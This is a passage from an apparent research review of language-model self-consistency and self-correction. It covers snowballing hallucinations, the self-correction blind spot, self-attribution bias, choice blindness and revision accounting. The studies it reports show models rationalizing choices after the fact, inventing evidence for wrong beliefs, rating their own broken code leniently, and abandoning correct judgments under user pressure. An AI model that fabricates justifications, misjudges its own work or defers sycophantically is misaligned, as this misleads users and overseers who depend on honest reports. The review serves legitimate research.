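These mismatches are not strictly contradictions, since an intention can be real even if a later action departs from it. The researchers also measured correlations, not whether a model remarked on a mismatch. They list as future work a test that gives models feedback about such mismatches.

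### Similar and opposed personality items

Personality questionnaires come closer to contradictory pairs, because some of their items mean nearly the same thing and others mean the opposite. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave 120 items to seven models from 2024 or earlier, among them GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B. Each item is a statement about the model, with five options from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate". The models answered every item both in isolation and in one continuing conversation.

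The researchers mainly measured repeatability, for instance as the share of items that received the same score in three runs with small changes to the prompt. When the runs listed the options in different orders, GPT-4 Turbo's share was 45% with separate conversations and 91% with a shared one. When they reworded the options, GPT-3.5 Turbo's share was 12% with separate conversations and 70% with a shared one. But when they reworded the instructions, Llama 3.1 8B's share was lower with a shared conversation (17%) than with separate ones (39%), and GPT-4 Turbo also did worse with a shared conversation.

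Sandhan and colleagues attribute the gains to in-context learning, in which the model imitates earlier questions and answers. They tested this by changing every earlier answer in the conversation history to "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate", an option the models had originally chosen only two or three times in 120. After the change, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo chose it 30 to 35 times, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely.

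A model that copies its earlier rating will look consistent only when two items call for the same answer, as "You take charge" and "You try to lead others" do. Copying produces a contradiction when the items call for opposite answers, as with "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say." Sandhan and colleagues examined 38 similar pairs and 73 opposed ones, and found that the models were consistent on the similar pairs but struggled with the opposed ones.

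Copying would produce this pattern, but the scoring may be flawed. The questionnaire reverses the scores of negatively worded items, so a model that denies distrusting people and also says it trusts them gets a high score on both. The researchers counted an opposed pair as consistent only if its two scores fell on opposite sides of 2.5. That rule is correct for raw ratings but would count consistent answers as errors if the scores were reversed, and the researchers don't make clear which they used. In their written account, they also compare the two types of pair rather than the shared and separate conversations, so it isn't clear how much of the difficulty came from sharing a conversation.

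DeepSeek R1, the one reasoning model tested at full size, gave identical scores on 64% of items in isolation but on only 14% when it could see the conversation history. The researchers suggest that it sometimes matched its previous answers and sometimes tried to guess what pattern the user expected.

Newer models can also be inconsistent within one conversation. *PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) questioned eight groups of persona agents, which are models playing a particular person, and then repeated the opening questions in the same session. None of the groups matched the overall consistency of 63 human participants, although that score also counts evasive answers and factual errors. Five of the groups ran on Gemini 3 Flash.

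### A choice made by a random draw

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows how a shared context can create agreement even when there was no earlier opinion to agree with. The experiment tested two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt listed ten numbered options, with instructions to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The test program wrote that reply itself, so the text up to that point was identical in every run, and no run contained a choice that the others lacked. When the models were then asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten.

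Shkolnikov then randomly sampled one of those answers, placed it in the conversation history and asked again. In about 99% of these branches, the model now preferred the sampled option.

When the prompt asked for a sentence beginning "I chose index N because", the models filled in the sampled option and gave a reason for it. These reasons were necessarily post-hoc rationalizations, because random sampling had determined the choice before the models wrote them. The scoring covered only the option number, not the quality of the reason. In a control condition, the prompt supplied both a choice and a reason, and the models repeated that reason.

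Each of these conversations would look consistent to a reader, but the model had no conflict to detect. The 99% should not be carried over to factual questions, because a model can correctly answer "Which option did you choose?" by reading its choice off the transcript. The answer to a factual question, such as a river's latitude, doesn't depend on the transcript, and the model may be able to give it correctly without reading it there.

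### Hallucination snowballing

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) studied false first answers. It tested the GPT-3.5 Turbo version of ChatGPT and GPT-4, both now outdated, on 1,500 yes-or-no questions. The questions asked whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. These questions take several steps to work out, but more than 95% of the time the models began with Yes or No and then gave their reasons.

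GPT-4, for example, said that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. In a new session, it correctly said that 13 does not divide 9677. On average across the three tasks, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its false supporting claims when it saw them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The researchers call it snowballing when a model commits to an early mistake and then makes others to stay consistent with it.

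In the 2024 version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues added Llama 2 70B Chat, which rejected 94%. They also reran the test on the March 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which rejected 91% and 93%. When they asked the original models to think step by step before answering, the error rate fell from 60% to 9% for GPT-3.5 and from 83% to 4% for GPT-4. This supports the idea that committing too early caused many of the errors. Step-by-step prompting was less reliable on questions that combined three problems, where both models still got more than half wrong.

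The study is weaker evidence that a visible answer prevents a model from noticing its mistake. Moving to a new session removed the earlier conversation but also replaced a hard question with a much easier one. GPT-4 was not asked whether 13 divides 9677 in the same conversation, straight after its false explanation, and it might have answered correctly there too. The separate checks also covered only false claims, for which the right reply was usually No, so a habit of answering No would have raised the score.

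Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, collected 111 answers to obscure factual questions from gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3.6-27B and ALLaM-2-7B. In each answer, the model had stated a wrong fact and built further claims on it. None of the answers included a correction. When the researchers replaced the wrong fact with the right one and had the model continue from there, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

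Replacing it with a different wrong fact worked about as well. When the researchers asked the 111 questions again in isolation, the models answered only 2 correctly. So in this test, the models were mostly elaborating on something they didn't know rather than defending an error they could have recognized.

As Sadi and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't refute the earlier study, because a model has little knowledge of obscure facts for an early commitment to override. The studies also checked different things, since Zhang and colleagues asked about the supporting claims while Sadi and colleagues repeated the original question. The size of the drop is also uncertain. The researchers selected answers that already built on an error, so almost any change to the opening would probably have reduced the number of later errors.

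A third study, *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), examined ordinary long answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, without inserting anything into them. It found that an unsupported claim was more likely after another unsupported claim than after a supported one. In answers that contained both sorts of claim, the ratio of these two probabilities rose from 1.08 to 1.71 as the models got larger. This fits snowballing, but unsupported claims may also cluster because some parts of a topic are harder than others.

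### Preventing a contradiction without detecting one

A shared context can make a model's answers agree through anchoring, in which the first answer biases the second towards agreement, even if the model does not detect a contradiction.

In the earlier example of the Ajay River and the Salar de Arizaro, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly answered No in 126 of 200 separate chats when asked whether the Salar is south of the river. If a shared conversation opened with that mistake, anchoring would lead the model to answer Yes when next asked whether the river is south of the Salar. The two answers would be compatible, but both would be false. In separate chats, the model answered the second question correctly 198 times out of 200, so sharing the context would remove the contradiction by making the model miss a question it nearly always gets right.

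The order of the questions makes a large difference. The table assumes that a shared conversation always makes the second answer agree with the first, and that Gemini's other 74 answers about the Salar were Yes. Nobody has run this experiment with the pair, so the last two rows are hypothetical.

| Design | Contradictory pairs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate chats | 63% | 68% |
| One chat, river question first | 0% | 99% |
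| One chat, Salar question first | 0% | 37% |

In general, if the model is right with probability *p* on the question that comes first in the shared conversation and *q* on the other, separate chats give an average accuracy of (*p* + *q*)/2, while perfect anchoring gives *p*. Anchoring therefore improves accuracy only if the model is better at the first question, but the contradiction rate is zero whichever question comes first.

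### Telling anchoring from detection

An experimenter can learn more from the second answer by grouping conversations by whether the first answer was right, then comparing the second answer's accuracy in each group with the model's accuracy in fresh chats. If the model anchors on its first answer, the second should be more accurate than in fresh chats when the first was right, and less accurate when it was wrong. A model that detects the conflict and knows the truth should be about as accurate as in fresh chats, even after a wrong first answer.

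Retractions are more direct evidence. If the model writes that its earlier answer about the Salar was wrong, it has detected something, whereas a consistent second answer with no comment could have come from anchoring, or from the model being able to answer both questions correctly anyway. The number-sequence experiments showed that models can give consistent answers without any shared context. The experimenter should also count retractions of correct first answers, because a model that retracts right and wrong answers equally often is not distinguishing between them.

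Scoring should also separate how a model handles an error from whether its final answer is right. *PHRBench* (2026), a benchmark with 4,820 items, does this for false statements that the experimenters planted in the prompt. It records whether each of 18 models accepted, avoided or corrected the false statement, and separately whether the final answer was right. A model can correct the planted error and still get the question wrong, or accept it and still reach the right answer.

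Experiments should also count doubt separately from revision, because a model can doubt a belief and still keep it, and its final answer won't show the doubt. *TuringSpace* (2026) gave models visual CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated programs, and examined the full reasoning of open-weight models that had formed a wrong belief early on. The models questioned the belief at least once in 89.4% of attempts but gave it up in only 7.5%, and they tended to invent evidence for it. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports similar behaviour in gpt-oss-20b, which repeated an early wrong answer with fabricated details as it reasoned for longer.

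The missing direct test would rule out anchoring, because the contradiction would exist before the model could read either answer. The experimenter would still have to decide whether to present the answers as the model's own, because doing so may change how strongly the model sticks to them.

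## Experiments that change whose answer the model thinks it is reading

An experimenter can show a model two of its earlier answers either in the model's own turns, as if it had just written them, or in a message from the user. Several researchers have kept a piece of text fixed and changed only its apparent author, and this often changes what the model does next. They planted a single wrong answer or misreported a single choice, but none used a contradictory pair, so their results are only indirect evidence about contradictions.

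A model has several cues about who wrote a text. Chat software labels each stretch of text with a role, such as "user" or "assistant" (the model itself). A sentence in the prompt can also name the author, and the text may resemble what the model would have written. G. and Lindsey found that a model's next-token predictions are more concentrated on its own text. They also found that Llama 3.1 70B's predictions were more concentrated when a passage appeared in the assistant's turn, regardless of who had written it.

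### The same error in two places

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors in the model's turn and in the user's. In the simplest case, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the planted error is "The answer is 3." In one version, the model's own reply begins with that sentence and the model continues from there. In the other, the sentence follows the question in the user's message, and the model replies in a new turn. A model that corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply knows the arithmetic, so its failure must have another cause.

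Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}},$$

where $A_{\text{own}}$ is the share of questions on which the model reaches the right final answer after an error in its own turn, and $A_{\text{user}}$ is the same share when the error is in the user's message. A model that recovers from 30% of the errors in its own turn and 80% of the user's has a blind spot of 1 − 0.3/0.8 = 62.5%.

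The test used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with an error that GPT-4.1 had written into the solution, and 448 harder problems with errors that language models had made on their own. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models from 2024 and early 2025, all run without long reasoning. Outsiders can't write the start of the reply for most closed models, but Tsui could test two. The blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025.

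| Claude Sonnet 4 | Correct after the user's error | Correct after an error in its own turn | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 99.7% | 42.7% | 57.2% |
| School mathematics | 97.4% | 65.5% | 32.8% |
| Harder mathematics | 87.7% | 57.6% | 34.4% |

Sonnet 4 did worst on the easiest questions, such as which letter comes after A. One likely reason is that "The answer is C" is a complete reply, so the model can stop there, whereas a math solution gives it more chances to keep working.

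The measure is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often the model recovers. Llama 3.1 8B has a blind spot of 88.9% on the harder problems, but its recovery rates are 2.0% and 18.1%, a gap of 16 percentage points. Sonnet 4 has a smaller blind spot on the trivial questions, but the gap is 57 points.

### What makes a model go back over its own text

Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. On the school mathematics problems, the 14 models' average accuracy after an error in their own turn rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, close to the 88.1% they reached when the error was in the user's turn. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models could therefore correct many of these errors, but did not do so without an added word.

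Tsui traces this to training data. In five common collections of example answers for training chat models, the median answer contains no words such as "Wait" or "However" that often introduce a correction. In two large collections of text by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170. Polished answers give a model few examples of a mistake being made and then corrected in the same reply.

To test the explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that include corrections, and the blind spot fell by 76.0%. Two of the three test sets were about mathematics but more than 98% of the traces were not, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correction. Part of the fall came from lower accuracy on the user's errors, which dropped on two of the three sets, for example from 79.7% to 67.8% on the trivial questions. But most of it came from higher accuracy after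 errors in the model's own turn, which rose from 13.6% to 61.9% on those questions and from 1.9% to 36.3% on school mathematics. Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some had negative ones, meaning that they recovered slightly more often from errors in their own turn than from errors in the user's.

Tsui also used steering, which changes a model's internal state directly. Tsui recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B at the last token of the planted error in both versions, then averaged the difference between the versions for each model. Subtracting this difference while the model processes an error in its own turn pushes its state towards its state when reading a user's text, without changing the words.

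On school mathematics, steering at the highest strength raised Llama's accuracy from 1.9% to 31.4%, while random steering of the same size raised it to 2.8%. When the error was in the user's message, Llama scored 65.2%, so steering closed a little under half of the gap. Steering had no clear effect on Qwen's answers to the trivial questions, where the gap was already small.

"Wait" hardly moves the model's state in this direction, yet it worked better. There must then be at least one other route to a correction, which does not depend on making the text look like someone else's. (*Self-Correction Bench* is not the only attempt at an explanation. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) proposes a mathematical account based on how errors propagate through a model's attention layers.)

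### Missing an error or not mentioning it

The two versions of Tsui's test differ in both the apparent author and the kind of response they invite. A user who writes "The answer is 3" invites a reply about whether that is right, while a half-finished reply by the model invites only a continuation. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate role from position in the conversation, and limits the claims to "conversational role rather than authorship". "Wait" raises a doubt without changing the author, so its effect suggests that much of the blind spot comes from the lack of any prompt to check.

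Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the model's own reasoning and kept the tasks on which the model continued without correcting it. In every version of the experiment, they then told the model to audit its reasoning and explicitly identify any wrong result. In the baseline, the claim appeared only in the model's reasoning. In the other versions, an identical copy also appeared in a user message, in a tool's output or in a block labelled as memory.

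The researchers counted how often each model explicitly rejected the claim in 30 tasks per combination of model and subject. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected it 16 times in the baseline and 28 times when the copy came from the user. GPT-4o went from 12 to 27, and Llama 3.3 70B went from none to 26 when the copy was in the memory block. At least one of the new labels produced a significant increase in 10 of the 12 combinations. The samples are too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

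One experiment tested whether a second copy helps simply by pointing at the error. Putting the copy in the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 6.7 percentage points, compared with 46.7 for a matched copy in the memory block. The label itself evidently matters, even when the model is told to look for mistakes.

Changing the label mainly affected what the models said and had no significant effect on the accuracy of their final answers. In the baseline, models often recalculated the value correctly and gave the right final answer without mentioning the wrong claim. A model asked to go over two conflicting answers might likewise give a new, consistent account without reporting that the old ones conflicted.

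The opposite effect appeared on problems that the model could otherwise solve. Qwen2.5 72B adopted a wrong claim 83% of the time when it came from the model's own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when it came from an outside source. That last rate rose to 70% when the researchers added a sentence telling the model to treat the memory block as true and not verify it.

### Errors the model really made

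Nearly all the errors so far were planted, but Tsui also tested three small models from 2024 on their own mistakes in mathematics and on factual questions. The blind-spot formula isn't useful here because the test included only errors that the model had left uncorrected. $A_{\text{own}}$ is therefore zero, and the formula gives 100% if the model catches even one error when it is attributed to the user.

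When Tsui presented these errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the type of question. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models knew enough to catch. They may not have known enough to catch the rest. Tsui also warns that the 64.5% figure reflects the controlled design and does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in actual use.

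Even the small figure may not be entirely due to the change of author. A model sometimes solves a problem on a second attempt, and Tsui did not present the same errors again as the model's own for comparison.

Relabelling may be able to help with more than 4% to 11% of contradictory pairs. Noticing that two answers conflict usually takes less knowledge than working out which one is false, so a contradictory pair may be closer to the planted arithmetic errors, where the model already has the knowledge it needs.

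Experiments with larger models show that whether a model actually wrote an answer can itself affect how the model judges it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, the newest being GPT-5, from August 2025. In one task, the models wrote code to fix software problems and rated how likely the code was to be correct, while automated tests checked whether it worked. The researchers compared the ratings models gave in the conversation where they had written the code with their ratings of the same code in a fresh chat, where it appeared in the user's message.

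When GPT-5 rated its own code in a fresh chat, the chance that it rated a randomly chosen working solution above a randomly chosen broken one was about 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when it gave the rating in the next turn of the original conversation, and to 0.89 when it gave the rating in the same reply as the code. Its ratings rose mainly for the broken code.

The bias often shrank or vanished when models rated other models' code in the same format. Planted text may therefore understate how lenient a model is towards text it wrote itself. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) raise a related problem in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*: recent models sometimes recognise planted text as foreign, or return to their usual answer without saying so.

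Khullar and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason. This seems at odds with the small blind spots that Tsui found in reasoning models, but the tasks differ. Training on corrections may teach a model to abandon a wrong step while solving a problem, without making it judge the finished solution more strictly.

### Choice blindness

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether a model notices when someone misreports its choice. The method comes from a psychology experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and the experimenters then secretly swapped the pictures. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps and often explained in detail why they preferred a face they had rejected, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

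Wu gave 200 pairs of chatbot replies to 15 models from 2024 and 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model picked the better reply in each pair and gave its reasons. Wu then told the model that it had preferred the other reply and asked what made that reply stronger, although the model's real choice was still in the context. Telling a model that it gave an answer it did not give is called misattribution.

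Nine of the models accepted the false report in at most 1.5% of trials. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%.

In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 accepted one of 100 misattributions and caught the other 99. In the case it accepted, the model had chosen reply B and called reply A "unhelpful and repetitive". After the misattribution, it praised A as clear and relevant and complained that B introduced a confusing tangent. The second verdict contradicts the first, which was still in the model's context. The argument for A is also a clear case of post-hoc rationalization, since the user's false statement had already settled the conclusion.

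Wu then ran a version in which the models gave only the letter of their choice, with no reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. The abstract describes this as blindness rising "from near-zero to over 50%" without the reasoning, and concludes that detection relies on shallow text matching. But acceptance rose significantly in only four of the 15 models and fell in one, while six detected nearly every misattribution with or without the reasons.

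Another problem for the text-matching explanation is that the chosen letter stayed in the conversation even in the version without reasons, so a model that merely compared the user's statement with its own earlier words could have caught every misattribution. If the model's earlier answer includes a paragraph about why A is unhelpful, the model can accept the misattribution only by contradicting that paragraph, whereas after a bare "B" it only has to overlook or override one letter. Accepting the misattribution also doesn't prove that the model missed the mismatch, because it might have detected it and gone along with the user anyway.

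In a test with contradictory pairs, bare Yes and No answers would make the conflict easy to see, but DeepSeek-R1's result suggests that some models attend much less to a bare answer than to one with an argument attached.

### Open pressure

In another condition, Wu reported the model's choice correctly but disagreed with it. The user said that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across 13 models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. (Wu left out two models because a coding error had mixed pressure with misattribution.)

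Most of these models had reliably rejected the calm misattribution. They could correctly report what they had chosen, but they abandoned that choice when the user objected. An experiment that confronts a model with its own contradiction therefore needs neutral wording. Otherwise, a change of answer may show only that the model defers to the user.

The median of 91.4% is hard to explain as careful reconsideration, because the user gave an opinion but no reason for it. Still, it does not show that the models were wrong to change, because judging which of two chatbot replies is better is partly a matter of taste, and it is reasonable to consider a user's opinion. The result is weaker evidence about questions of fact, such as which of two places is farther south, where the user's preference has no bearing on the answer.

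### The comparison with people

Wu ran a similar experiment with 50 people, who each compared 20 pairs of replies. In four of these comparisons, the page where they explained their choice showed the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They did not report 91% of these swaps.

People appeared to do far worse than any of the models, but the conditions were very different. The participants could no longer see both replies side by side and had no record of their choice, so they had to rely on memory. The models could reread everything, and even in the version without reasons they had a written record.

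The written justifications also suggest that some people partly noticed the swap. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, people reported nothing wrong, but their justification described the reply they had originally chosen. The justification clearly drew on the substituted text in only 21% of the trials. People reported the swap in another 9%, and the remaining justifications were too vague to classify.

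### The same answer credited to another model

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google DeepMind and University College London, tested the effect of an earlier answer when it was attributed to each of two sources. Models chose between two possible latitudes for a city, and a second message then asked for a final answer. The researchers either left the first answer visible or replaced it with "xx". The second message also described advice from a fictitious second model, which agreed, disagreed or gave no information, and gave that model's supposed accuracy.

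Gemma 3 12B, from March 2025, changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and the advice gave no information, the model never changed its answer. People similarly tend to favour options they have already chosen, a tendency psychologists call choice-supportive bias.

With the first answer hidden, a "change of mind" only means that the model's two answers differ, much as they might in separate contexts. Comparing the visible and hidden conditions is therefore another way to measure anchoring. This study adds a test of whether anchoring depends on the supposed author. In a further experiment, the second message credited the first answer to a different model of similar size, so Gemma no longer had reason to treat it as its own. The anchoring disappeared. Gemma departed from the answer in 33.2% of cases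 when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, which is not a significant difference.

The researchers also checked whether Gemma was simply copying its first answer. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a question it could always answer correctly, and sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma switched away from a wrong first answer in 74.5% of cases and from a correct one in 8.8%, so it was clearly reading the question again. But it still kept an obviously wrong answer about a quarter of the time, averaged over all the kinds of advice.

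The crediting experiment appears to conflict with Khullar and colleagues' finding that naming the author had little effect. In their test of explicit labels, the code was in the user's message, and telling the model that it had written the code typically changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten. In the latitude experiment, the answer seems to have stayed in the model's turn while the next message attributed it to someone else. Telling the model who wrote an answer may cancel the bias that comes from the answer being in the model's own turn, but not create that bias when the answer is in the user's message. The two studies used different models and tasks, so this is a guess.

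GPT-4o, the larger Gemma 3 27B and the early reasoning model o1-preview also changed their answers less often when those answers were shown to them. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and none of the studies described here tested the leading models of late 2026.

### Too much weight on contrary advice

The same experiments show that a model can hold on to its own answer and still give way too easily. Suppose that a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser with an accuracy of 70% disagrees. If the adviser's answer is independent evidence, the model's confidence should fall to

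$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63,$$

so it should keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B instead switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 96%. Even when the adviser had an accuracy of 50%, no better than a coin toss, Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below 77%. Its confidence moved about 2.6 times as far as it should have after opposing advice, but only about 1.1 times as far after supporting advice.

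Gemma followed opposing advice 39.2% of the time when it could see its own answer, compared with 85.0% when it could not. Seeing the answer made little difference to GPT-4o, which changed it in 83.8% of cases after opposing advice, compared with 87.9% when the answer was hidden. With uninformative advice, GPT-4o changed a visible answer in only 0.7% of cases. This resembles Wu's results, in which models rejected a false report of what they had chosen but then abandoned that choice under pressure.

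### The transcript as a record and as evidence

Tsui found that models correct errors too rarely when the errors appear in their own turn. Wu argues that models rely on the text of their earlier answer to detect a false report. These findings are compatible because the models were given different questions in the two experiments, even though together they can make models seem both too trusting of their own text and too dependent on it.

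In Wu's experiment, the question is what the model said, and its earlier text is the proper evidence for that and usually the only evidence. Shkolnikov demonstrated this with the secret-choice game described earlier. When the prompt stated which option was the secret choice, both models recovered the underlying value in all 160 tests, whereas the original game had given them no choice to recover. Wu contrasts text matching with "genuine self-monitoring", but a model in a new turn has few ways to remember a choice other than consulting the transcript. DeepSeek-R1's weakness was that it often failed to use the available record.

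In Tsui's experiment, the question is whether the text is true. That the model wrote the text, or seems to have written it, is little evidence of this, since the model could work out the answer again without knowing who wrote it. The choice-supportive bias shows the harm in treating authorship as support. Gemma's confidence rose by about 21 percentage points just because it could see its own answer.

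With a contradictory pair, the model must accept the transcript as an accurate record of two answers while treating neither answer as established. If both answers appear in the model's own turns, its bias towards its own text gives it no reason to prefer one over the other. That bias might make the model less willing to reject either answer and more inclined to look for a reading on which both are true, but nobody has measured this.

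The results of Tsui and of Chen and colleagues suggest that moving both answers into a user's message would probably make the model more likely to report a conflict. But the experiment would then test whether the model can find a contradiction in someone else's text. Putting one answer in the model's turn and the other in the user's would be worse. The model would appear to be disagreeing with the user, so its response could reflect deference to contrary opinions rather than whether it noticed the contradiction.

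## Experiments that ask a model to review a single answer

A contradictory pair comes with proof that something is wrong, because the two answers can't both be true. A single answer has no such proof attached. Most research on self-correction nevertheless shows a model one answer that it has just given and asks it to look again, without saying whether the answer is right. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction if no tool, human, answer key or other model supplies feedback. It usually has three steps:

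1. The model answers a question.
2. The model reads the question and its answer and writes a critique.
3. The model reads the critique and gives a revised answer, which may be the same as before.

Some experiments combine the last two steps in one prompt.

Suppose Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed only its claim that the Salar de Arizaro is not south of the Ajay River. To reject that claim, it would have to recall the latitudes or find a flaw in its own argument about continents. If it could also read its answer to the reversed question, it could tell that one answer was wrong because both were No. Detecting an error is therefore harder with a single answer. But correcting a contradictory pair truthfully also requires this harder judgment, because the model must decide which answer is wrong.

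### The arithmetic of a second look

A second look can fix wrong answers, but it can also spoil right ones. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first, *b* the share of those right answers that the model changes to wrong ones, and *c* the share of the wrong answers that it corrects. The accuracy after revision is

$$a(1-b) + (1-a)c.$$

If a model starts at 80% accuracy, then changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrects 15% of its wrong ones, its accuracy falls to 79% (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.76 + 0.03 = 0.79). Accuracy falls even though the model corrects wrong answers at three times the rate at which it changes right ones, because it started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

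Revision breaks even when the gain (1 − *a*)*c* equals the loss *ab*, which means

$$c = \frac{ab}{1-a}.$$

This model starts at 80% accuracy and changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones, so it would need to correct 20% of its errors (0.04/0.20) to stay at 80%. A model that started at 95% and changed the same share of its right answers to wrong ones would need to correct 95% of its errors to stay at 95%.

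Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, applied the same accounting to 29 open-weight models. Two of them, both Llama 3.1 models from 2024, corrected the same share of their errors on different tasks, with opposite results:

| | Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | Llama 3.1 70B, reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Right answers spoiled | 44 of 230 (19.1%) | 159 of 2,921 (5.4%) |
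| Wrong answers corrected | 381 of 1,089 (35.0%) | 122 of 349 (35.0%) |
| Correction rate needed to break even | 4.0% | 45.6% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

The smaller model changed right answers to wrong ones at more than three times the larger model's rate, but its accuracy still rose because it had so few right answers to begin with.

Revision is much more likely to improve accuracy when the model's answers contradict each other. If a model answers No to two reversed questions about places at different latitudes, exactly one of the answers is right. That makes *a* equal to one half, so the break-even point is *c* = *b*. Revising such pairs therefore raises accuracy whenever the model corrects wrong answers at a higher rate than it changes right answers to wrong ones, however accurate it is on other questions.

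### Early gains and the answer key

The first reports were encouraging. In Self-Refine, a 2023 method, a model alternates between giving feedback on its answer and revising it. This improved performance by 20% on average across the tasks tested, though Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Output Critique* that the gains in mathematics were modest.

Huang and colleagues (2023) then showed in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some reported gains in reasoning depended on an answer key. The experimenters had checked each answer against the key and stopped the revision once the answer was right. The model therefore could not change a right answer to a wrong one, so *b* was zero and accuracy could only rise. With the numbers above, accuracy would rise from 80% to 83% with the key and fall to 79% without it. Even a model that picked a different option at random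 would improve under this rule. When Huang and colleagues removed the key, the models of that time often failed to improve.

According to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* by Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), Kamoi and colleagues (2024) argued in a critical survey that the literature often overstated self-correction because of impractical set-ups or unfair comparisons.

*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argued instead that self-correction is universal, provided that the prompt is unbiased and the temperature is zero (no random sampling). That study covered four models and six datasets and gave no error bars. Later results don't support the claim that the ability is universal. Stav and colleagues also used a temperature of zero, and some of their models still lost accuracy.

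### Tasks where an answer can be checked

Stav and colleagues compared tasks whose answers are easy to check with tasks whose answers are not. In one easy-to-check task, the model received a logical formula and had to find true or false values for its variables that satisfy every clause. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. Answers were hardest to check on the multiple-choice questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

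The five models were from 2025 and early 2026. The rates below follow from the published shares of each outcome:

| Model | Formulas: spoiled / corrected | Formulas: accuracy | Exam: spoiled / corrected | Exam: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6% / 50% | 34.6% → 65.0% | 63% / 10% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% / 74% | 75.6% → 93.6% | 77% / 12% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1% / 68% | 78.6% → 92.7% | 63% / 17% | 13.5% → 20.0% |
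| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1% / 58% | 60.7% → 82.9% | 52% / 19% | 16.5% → 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro (3 Preview on formulas, 2.5 on the exam) | 0% / 100% | 97.0% → 100% | 27% / 16% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

Accuracy rose in every row on both tasks, but the exam gains are weak evidence that models corrected their errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 77% of its right exam answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy rose only because it had so few right answers to lose. If its second answer had been unrelated to its first, both would have been right on about 1.5% of the questions (0.11 × 0.135). Both were right on 2.5%, so the revision looks much more like a second guess than a correction. Only DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite improved significantly on the exam.

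On the formulas, the models kept nearly all their right answers and corrected at least half of the wrong ones. This result is the most relevant to contradictory pairs. If a clause comes out false, a reader can tell that the proposed values are wrong without knowing the right ones, and two incompatible answers likewise show that at least one of them is wrong. The models seem able to use such proof when they can work it out from the text. The analogy is loose, though, because a contradiction between two arguments in ordinary prose can be much harder to see than a false clause.

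Results were similar on a third benchmark, BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated how easy the answers to each type of task were to verify, and the average gain from revision tended to be larger on the types they rated easier (a rank correlation of 0.65). On BBEH's multiple-choice questions, Mistral Large and Claude Haiku 4.5 became slightly less accurate after revision.

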